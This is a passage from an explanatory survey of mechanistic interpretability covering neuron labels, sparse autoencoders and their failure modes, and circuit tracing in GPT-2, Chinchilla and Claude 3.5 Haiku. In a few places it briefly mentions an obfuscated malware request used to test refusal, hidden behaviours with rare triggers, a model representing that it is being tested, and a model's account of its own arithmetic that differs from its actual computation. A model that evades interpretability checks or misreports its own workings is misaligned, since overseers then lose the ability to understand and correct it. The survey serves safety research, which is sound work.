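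An automated description of when a neuron fires can miss what the neuron does. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, although its effect on the output is simple. An automated description of when it fires does not mention "John".

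Together, these studies make it hard to argue that neurons in language models are mostly illegible. However, they all use models with published weights. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether the techniques would apply to models with secret architectures.

### Do named neurons explain behaviour?

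Labelling every neuron would not explain how the neurons produce a behaviour together. In the modular addition network, for example, many neurons follow a wave of a single frequency. Someone could correctly label each one "frequency 14" or "frequency 35" without suspecting that the network does addition. Nanda and colleagues also had to work out how the waves combine.

Several replies to Cammarata address this gap. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind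 found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they refer to different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons that have a recognisable function. Hilton's is the share of a model's workings that anyone can explain, which would be hard to measure to two decimal places.

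The size of the remaining problem is easier to see in a study that inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published in late November. This group took the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had reported and asked how many neurons other models must keep for each token to stay within it. They tested 23 models with published weights. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

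| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If each neuron had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma model would total nearly three million words. Explaining one particular behaviour would not require all of them, but a full account can be too long to read even when each neuron is easy to interpret, and the problem gets worse as models get larger.

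The same group also counted an expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched because it is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

The obvious remedy is to find the few neurons that matter for one behaviour and ignore the rest. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, produced automated descriptions of neurons in 2024. In November 2025 its researchers showed that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful, a result that inneratom-ai credit as foundational. Neurons therefore need not be an obstacle to circuit analysis, but Transluce's researchers found that neuron descriptions and neuron circuits were not enough to explain complex behaviour.

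Some of the difficulty appears even in factual recall, which is simpler than most behaviour that worries safety researchers. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them individually, but the fact was not stored in any one place.

Names for neurons can be useful even without a full explanation. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

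## Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

If a network stores its features in superposition, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn a dictionary of the features' directions from the network's activations. Training an SAE requires no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. But there is no list of the network's true features to check the dictionary against.

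### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a much longer list *z*, with one entry for each latent in the dictionary:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation:

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are weights that training adjusts. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent, and each entry of *z* is the strength with which that latent fires. Training minimises

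loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most entries of *z* to zero. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that this number changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Designers also usually fix the length of each column of *D* at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of *z* and lengthening the columns to compensate, without reducing the number of active latents.

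The loss can mislead. Suppose, for example, that the activation is (1.0, 0.2), the dictionary has a single latent in the direction (1, 0), *c* is zero and λ is 0.2. The loss is lowest when the latent fires at 0.9, so the SAE returns (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, so the SAE explains about 95% of the activation's squared length, which is 1.04.

The penalty makes the first coordinate slightly too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Raising the coordinate to 1.0 would cut the error from 0.05 to 0.04 but increase the penalty from 0.18 to 0.20. The TopK design avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest entries of *z*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

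The second coordinate is missing because no latent points in its direction. If that coordinate recorded whether a request was harmful, a detector that read the SAE's output could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones, despite the score of 95%. Something similar seems to happen in real models. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes for harmful intent on SAE reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on new kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

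### From activations to named latents

A trained SAE is only a list of numbered directions. Researchers usually get from a model to a labelled dictionary in six steps:

1. Choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.
2. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the activation at that place for every token.
3. Train the SAE on those activations.
4. For each latent, gather passages in which it fires.
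5. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
6. Score the description by how well it predicts the latent's behaviour on other passages.

Researchers score descriptions in several ways. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use tests that need less. In detection, the language model picks out the passages in which the latent fires. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent fires on those tokens.

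Many descriptions do well on these tests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report an average detection score of 0.72 out of 1 for SAEs trained on a small model. One latent, described as responding to adverbs of frequency such as "often", scored 0.94.

But a description can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but not to most other uses of the word. The description "the word stop" still got a high score on an early version of simulation. They found that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific.

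An average over latents can also mislead. Suppose 990 latents have clear meanings and each fires on one token in a thousand, while ten have no clear meaning and each fires on every second token. About 99% of a random sample of latents would be interpretable, but on a typical token, about five of the six active latents would not be. Smith and colleagues therefore tried weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

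### How far researchers have scaled SAEs

Researchers first trained SAEs on small language models. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and found that the latents consistently got better naming scores than the baselines, especially in early layers. Within a year, laboratories were training SAEs on commercial models. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (2024), SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so that outside researchers could study large dictionaries without paying to train them.

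| Year | Model studied | Latents | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pythia-70M | Several dictionary sizes | 20 million activations |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million, of which 12 million ever fired | Not given here |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 billion to 16 billion tokens |

The computing needed to train a sparse autoencoder rises faster than the size of its dictionary. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of latents in the dictionary to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times as large would therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and about ten times as much computing per token, or about 45 times as much computing in total. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

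An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so an SAE with a million latents has more than 4.6 billion weights in its encoder and decoder. That is more than the whole model has, and the SAE covers only one layer. The Gemma figures come from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

Enthusiasm for SAEs had declined by 2025. That year, after disappointing results on detecting harmful intent and similar findings elsewhere, Smith and colleagues said their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for some tasks, such as exploring a model's unexplained failures. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, in 2025. Barez and colleagues later listed the two Gemma Scope collections as the main open SAEs for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

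### Reconstruction error as lost training

Explained variance treats every part of an activation as equally important. A more practical test replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often compare the damage with what happens when they set the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (*L*(zero) − *L*(SAE)) / (*L*(zero) − *L*(original))

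Here *L* is the model's prediction loss. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues put little weight on that figure because the baseline is zeroing the residual stream, which severely damages the model's predictions. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, an SAE that raised it to 2.2 would still score 98%, even though a rise of 0.2 can be a large decline in a language model's performance.

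They preferred to measure the drop in performance in terms of training compute. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model would if trained with 10% of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4. This doesn't mean that the SAE misses 90% of the features, since the later stages of training improve predictions much less per unit of compute than the early ones. But a model probably acquires many of its subtler abilities in those later stages, and safety researchers would like to understand those abilities too.

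It is unclear whether larger dictionaries could close the gap. Gao and colleagues fitted error curves that level off above zero when the number of active latents stays fixed. They suggest this may be because activations contain some unstructured noise or other kinds of structure.

### Dead latents

Large dictionaries can also waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which almost never fire. The usual threshold is no activity over 10 million tokens. Nearly two thirds of the latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were dead, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% in their own runs when they took no steps to prevent dead latents.

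They fixed most of the problem by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 SAE were dead. But *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, still found many nearly dead latents in some recent designs when only about 15 latents could fire at once. An improved version of the extra loss term reduced the number.

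### Splitting and absorption

Some defects come from the sparsity objective itself. As a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. A small SAE might have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one has separate latents for the letters, the digits and encoded text. Splitting can be useful when the finer categories matter, but it is a problem if the model uses the general category and the dictionary no longer contains it.

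A single latent can also combine several features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents could cover these, with two active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time, so a large enough SAE will tend to learn the nine even if the network treats colour and shape separately. When they trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

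Leask and colleagues also inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some reduced the reconstruction error because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others increased it because they duplicated what was already there. When the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one were new. These results are a problem for anyone hoping to find the network's basic units, since small dictionaries are incomplete and the latents in large ones are often compounds. They suggest trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

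Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that seemed to fire on words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected the first letter in the activation. A separate latent for "short" fired instead.

To check that this second latent carried the first-letter information, they ablated it, and the model became much less likely to answer S. They then removed only the part of the latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction and repeated the ablation, which now had almost no effect. The latent for "short" was therefore encoding the word's first letter in place of the "starts with S" latent.

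The penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions *s* and *t*, each of length 1, and the activation for the word is *s* + *t*. If an SAE has one latent for each direction, both must fire at 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second latent points along (*s* + *t*)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone by firing at √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but with the lower penalty the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on this word, even though the word starts with S.

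Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE trained on artificial data with four features recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They then tested hundreds of SAEs trained on real language models and found absorption in every one. It was worse in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. A latent labelled "deception" could therefore look right in every example a researcher reads and still miss particular kinds of deception.

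### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known fix is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each also had to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. The loss adds up all five reconstruction errors. If "starts with S" is an early latent and "short" a late one, the failure of "starts with S" to fire on the word "short" now raises the error of the smaller dictionaries, which have no other latent to make up for it.

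They compared this with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Both SAEs used an average of 40 latents per token on Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. The small loss of reconstruction quality seems well worth accepting, which is a good reason not to rank SAEs by reconstruction error alone. Smith and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, called the design an optimistic sign.

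Latents are still not fully dependable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a prompt can turn off latents that were active without it. The cause remains unclear. If it were absorption, Matryoshka SAEs should have behaved quite differently from other designs, and they did not. Interference between overlapping directions also seems too weak to account for the size of the effect.

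### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training an SAE begins from random weights, and a number called the seed determines them. If SAEs recovered the network's true features, SAEs trained with different seeds should find nearly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

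Some of the latents that appeared in only one SAE were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only one SAE could easily miss a feature like this.

Overlap between runs was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training, and SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty, had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Even so, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a method whose results vary from run to run can't be reliably recovering the true features.

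Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The team used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions, which may partly explain why their figure differs from the earlier ones.

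Deleting the stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting the unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Many unstable latents also responded to superficial patterns. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

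The individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. The circles in the modular addition network show how this can happen. Each circle lies in a plane, and any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe it equally well. The seed might determine which two an SAE finds, but either way the SAE would have found a plane that the network really uses.

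Gerasimov and colleagues also propose a partial fix. They pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. However, the method multiplies the compute needed for training, and it selects against rare latents. That may be a poor trade for safety work, because a hidden behaviour with an unusual trigger would also be rare and would hardly affect average performance.

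Matryoshka training doesn't solve the problem either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear in each run.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high naming scores show that an SAE has found what a network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they randomized the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained SAEs on the resulting networks, which had learned nothing, and ran the usual naming and scoring procedure on 100 latents from each SAE.

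In many settings, the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially for the largest ones. The gap was clearer for small models, consistent with Anthropic's 2023 finding that naming scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The researchers also checked the scoring procedure by giving a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The scores fell almost to chance, so the procedure was detecting something.

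The SAEs trained on random networks were probably detecting structure in the text. If the embeddings are already sparse combinations of directions, so that *x* = *Dz*, multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, an equally sparse combination of new directions. An SAE can then find latents that respond to particular words, which a language model can easily describe. The latents from random networks did tend to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the average score for failing to measure what SAEs find in trained models, and don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value there.

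*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the network, freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training only the rest. Fully trained SAEs were only 3–8% better than these partly random ones when a classifier could use five latents to recognise a concept. Another version, whose random decoder directions could change only slightly during training, preserved the language model's predictions about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better.

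These controls make it hard to accept a dictionary based on its reconstruction and naming scores. Barez and colleagues recommend testing individual latents by intervention. Ablating a latent should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it should produce the concept, and neither edit should affect much else.

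## Circuits in large models and the problem of scale

Even a good dictionary of latents is only a list of parts. To explain a behaviour, researchers also have to find out which parts affect which others, and that gets harder as models grow. One of the first detailed successes on a language model involved a simple task in a small network.

### Twenty-six attention heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

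The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they swapped in its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, let the change reach the output only by a chosen route, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They then looked for the heads that feed the ones they had found. The search produced 26 heads in seven classes, three of which do the main work:

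1. Duplicate token heads respond to the second "John" and write the position of the first one into the residual stream.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The other heads help detect the repetition, act as backups, or make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

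To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average that carried no information about the right name. The circuit alone kept 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names. It did less well on a test of completeness. If the circuit is complete, deleting some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets where the two results differed by up to 87% of the model's original gap. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLPs do, although the model can't do the task when all of them after the first layer are removed.

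The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, whereas with an extra mention of John the rate was 0.4%. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

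### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

A year later, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried similar tools on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* focuses on multiple-choice exam questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The researchers studied only how the model gets from the correct text to the correct letter, not how it knows the answer.

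The researchers were fairly successful at finding the relevant components. Of more than 5,000 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect favoring the right letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it. The researchers could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance.

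It was harder to work out what those three dimensions represent. The team guessed that they encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with semicolons made no real difference, which fit the guess. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads therefore seem to use both something general about lists and something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers wrote pseudocode for the heads but warned that its variable names are only roughly right.

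The researchers also did not find most of the circuit, and they describe their results as noisy and at times contradictory. Their study suggests that methods for locating components can work on a large model even when the components remain hard to understand.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

Whole heads and MLPs are coarse units, and each can do many jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that traces connections between learned latents instead. It has eight steps:

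1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation from that same activation, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is *ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃, where *a*₁ lists the activations of the layer-1 latents and *D*₁₃ holds the weights from those latents to layer 3.
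2. Build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs.
3. Choose one prompt and add error terms, which make up the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. The replacement model's output on this prompt now matches the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms.
4. Freeze the attention patterns, fixing how much each token attends to each other token at the values from the original run. With the rescaling factors also fixed, each latent's input becomes a simple sum of contributions.
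5. Draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of a connection is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. If a latent receives 1.2 from a "Texas" latent, 0.6 from a "capital" latent and 0.2 from an error term, for instance, then 10% of its input is unexplained.
6. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes.
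7. Label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.
8. Suppress or activate a group in the original model and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the replacement model might reach the same output in a different way. The outputs also often differ before the error terms are added. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million latents gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

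### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The modular addition network treated addition as rotation. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use a collection of rough and exact rules instead.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. In one path, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of endings, which activates a latent for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, using latents for numbers near 30, numbers near 59 and sums near 92. The final latents combine a sum near 92 with an ending of 5 to give 95.

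The researchers then suppressed the "ends in 6" latents. This disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" latents should have given 92, but the model answered 91. So the two paths look real, but the explanation doesn't predict every output.

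Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when someone asks Claude how it did this sum, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. A black-box method that relied on that description would have been wrong about how Claude did the sum.

Addition is also an unusually easy case, because researchers can test a latent on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see when it fires. When Ameisen and colleagues relied on ordinary text examples, they made many labelling mistakes, such as taking the latent for "6 plus 9" to represent any sum ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for something like refusal, where there is no complete list of cases to check.

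### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Several known gaps help explain the failures.

Freezing the attention patterns hides why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the label in front of 1945, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The Chinchilla team had studied this kind of question with older tools, which at least identified heads that attend to the right letter. Later work has traced some attention patterns but has rarely found simple circuits, apparently because the computation is spread over many heads.

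Error terms can also hide the part of a computation that researchers most want to see. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This gap is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers tend to write unusual prompts.

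A third gap is that the graph includes only active latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default and turn off when the model recognises a famous name. An explanation of why the model invents facts about somebody has to mention these latents, but the graph omits them when they are off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

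The intervention checks gave mixed results. The influence of one latent on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When the researchers perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the two changed similarly one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

### The arithmetic of scale

For models of moderate size, the time people need to understand the graphs is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, or less than a day on 200 of them. According to Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand each circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

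Longer prompts make the graphs much larger. Suppose a model has 60 layers, 100 latents are active in each layer for each token, and the prompt has 1,000 tokens. The number of nodes is

100 × 60 × 1,000 = 6 million

and the number of possible pairs is

6,000,000 × 5,999,999 / 2 ≈ 18 trillion.

Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to earlier tokens, which rules out about half the pairs. Checking the remaining 8.9 trillion at one second each would take about 280,000 years.

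These assumptions apply to a method that trains a separate dictionary for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder needs far fewer latents, because one latent can replace similar latents in every layer. The largest one for Haiku averaged 235 active latents per token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens produce 235,000 nodes and about 28 billion pairs of nodes, still far too many to read.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of connections by a factor of 500, though the factors depend on the length of the prompt. The researchers give these figures for a short prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

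| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph; error terms and pruned nodes count as missing. The default setting keeps fewer than a quarter as many nodes as the 0.95 threshold does and lowers completeness by 0.17, which seems a good trade-off for a first look.

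It is less clear that pruning is a good trade for safety. Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on a single next token. Many weak influences could be important together, and a latent with little effect on this token might matter a great deal for a later one. For example, a model's representation that it is being tested might barely affect most of the words it writes.

### From one token to a long task

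An attribution graph explains the scores for one token, given all the text before it. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Most tokens are surely not worth the effort, but someone still has to choose which tokens to analyze.

Sampling adds to the problem because chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If 20 positions in a reply each had two plausible options, there would be about a million possible replies (2²⁰). A developer who wants to know why a model occasionally does something harmful may have to explain why only some of these replies are harmful.

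The cause of a word can also lie far back in the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line of verse ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it. The team found planned words in about half of the poems it examined. To explain "rabbit", researchers had to look at the end of the previous line. A model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words, with plans and intermediate results that it uses much later. Anthropic says that analysing text of this length will require improving both the method and the way people make sense of its output, perhaps with help from AI.

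When an agent searches the web or runs a program, the result becomes part of its input, so some causes of its behavior are outside the network. A graph might show how the model used a search result, but not why the search engine returned it. If the web page changes the next day, the same model may behave differently.

Long tasks leave a long written record, and reading it takes much less work than tracing circuits. The written reasoning may not be what determines the model's output, as the addition example shows, but it is available for every step.

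### Barriers that more computing power does not remove

GPT-2 small showed a surprising capacity for self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with damage. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout.

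Ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant. The obvious remedy is to delete components in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and one with 100 components has about 10³⁰. That is why Wang and colleagues tested their circuit's completeness on only a sample of subsets.

Even when the number of subsets is large, there could be a fast way to find a circuit without checking them all. In a 2025 paper on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham examined whether such a method exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, so they can rule out a fast method that works on every possible network without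 ruling out one that works on most trained models. Still, they give reason to doubt that faster chips alone will solve the problem.

Different circuits can also fit the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's score of 3.56, while their own circuit differed from it by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the simpler circuit, even though it omits heads known to affect the answer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of ambiguity perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

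The choice of tool can have a similar effect. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder moved them all to the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark latents seem to reinforce each other from layer to layer. More computing power would measure both graphs more precisely, but it would not settle which one describes the model better.

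If two circuits make the same predictions about the inputs a developer cares about, either will do. The choice between them matters when their predictions match on every test so far but differ in a situation that nobody has tried.

### Simpler models and automated researchers

One response is to train models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections to trace. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

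One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

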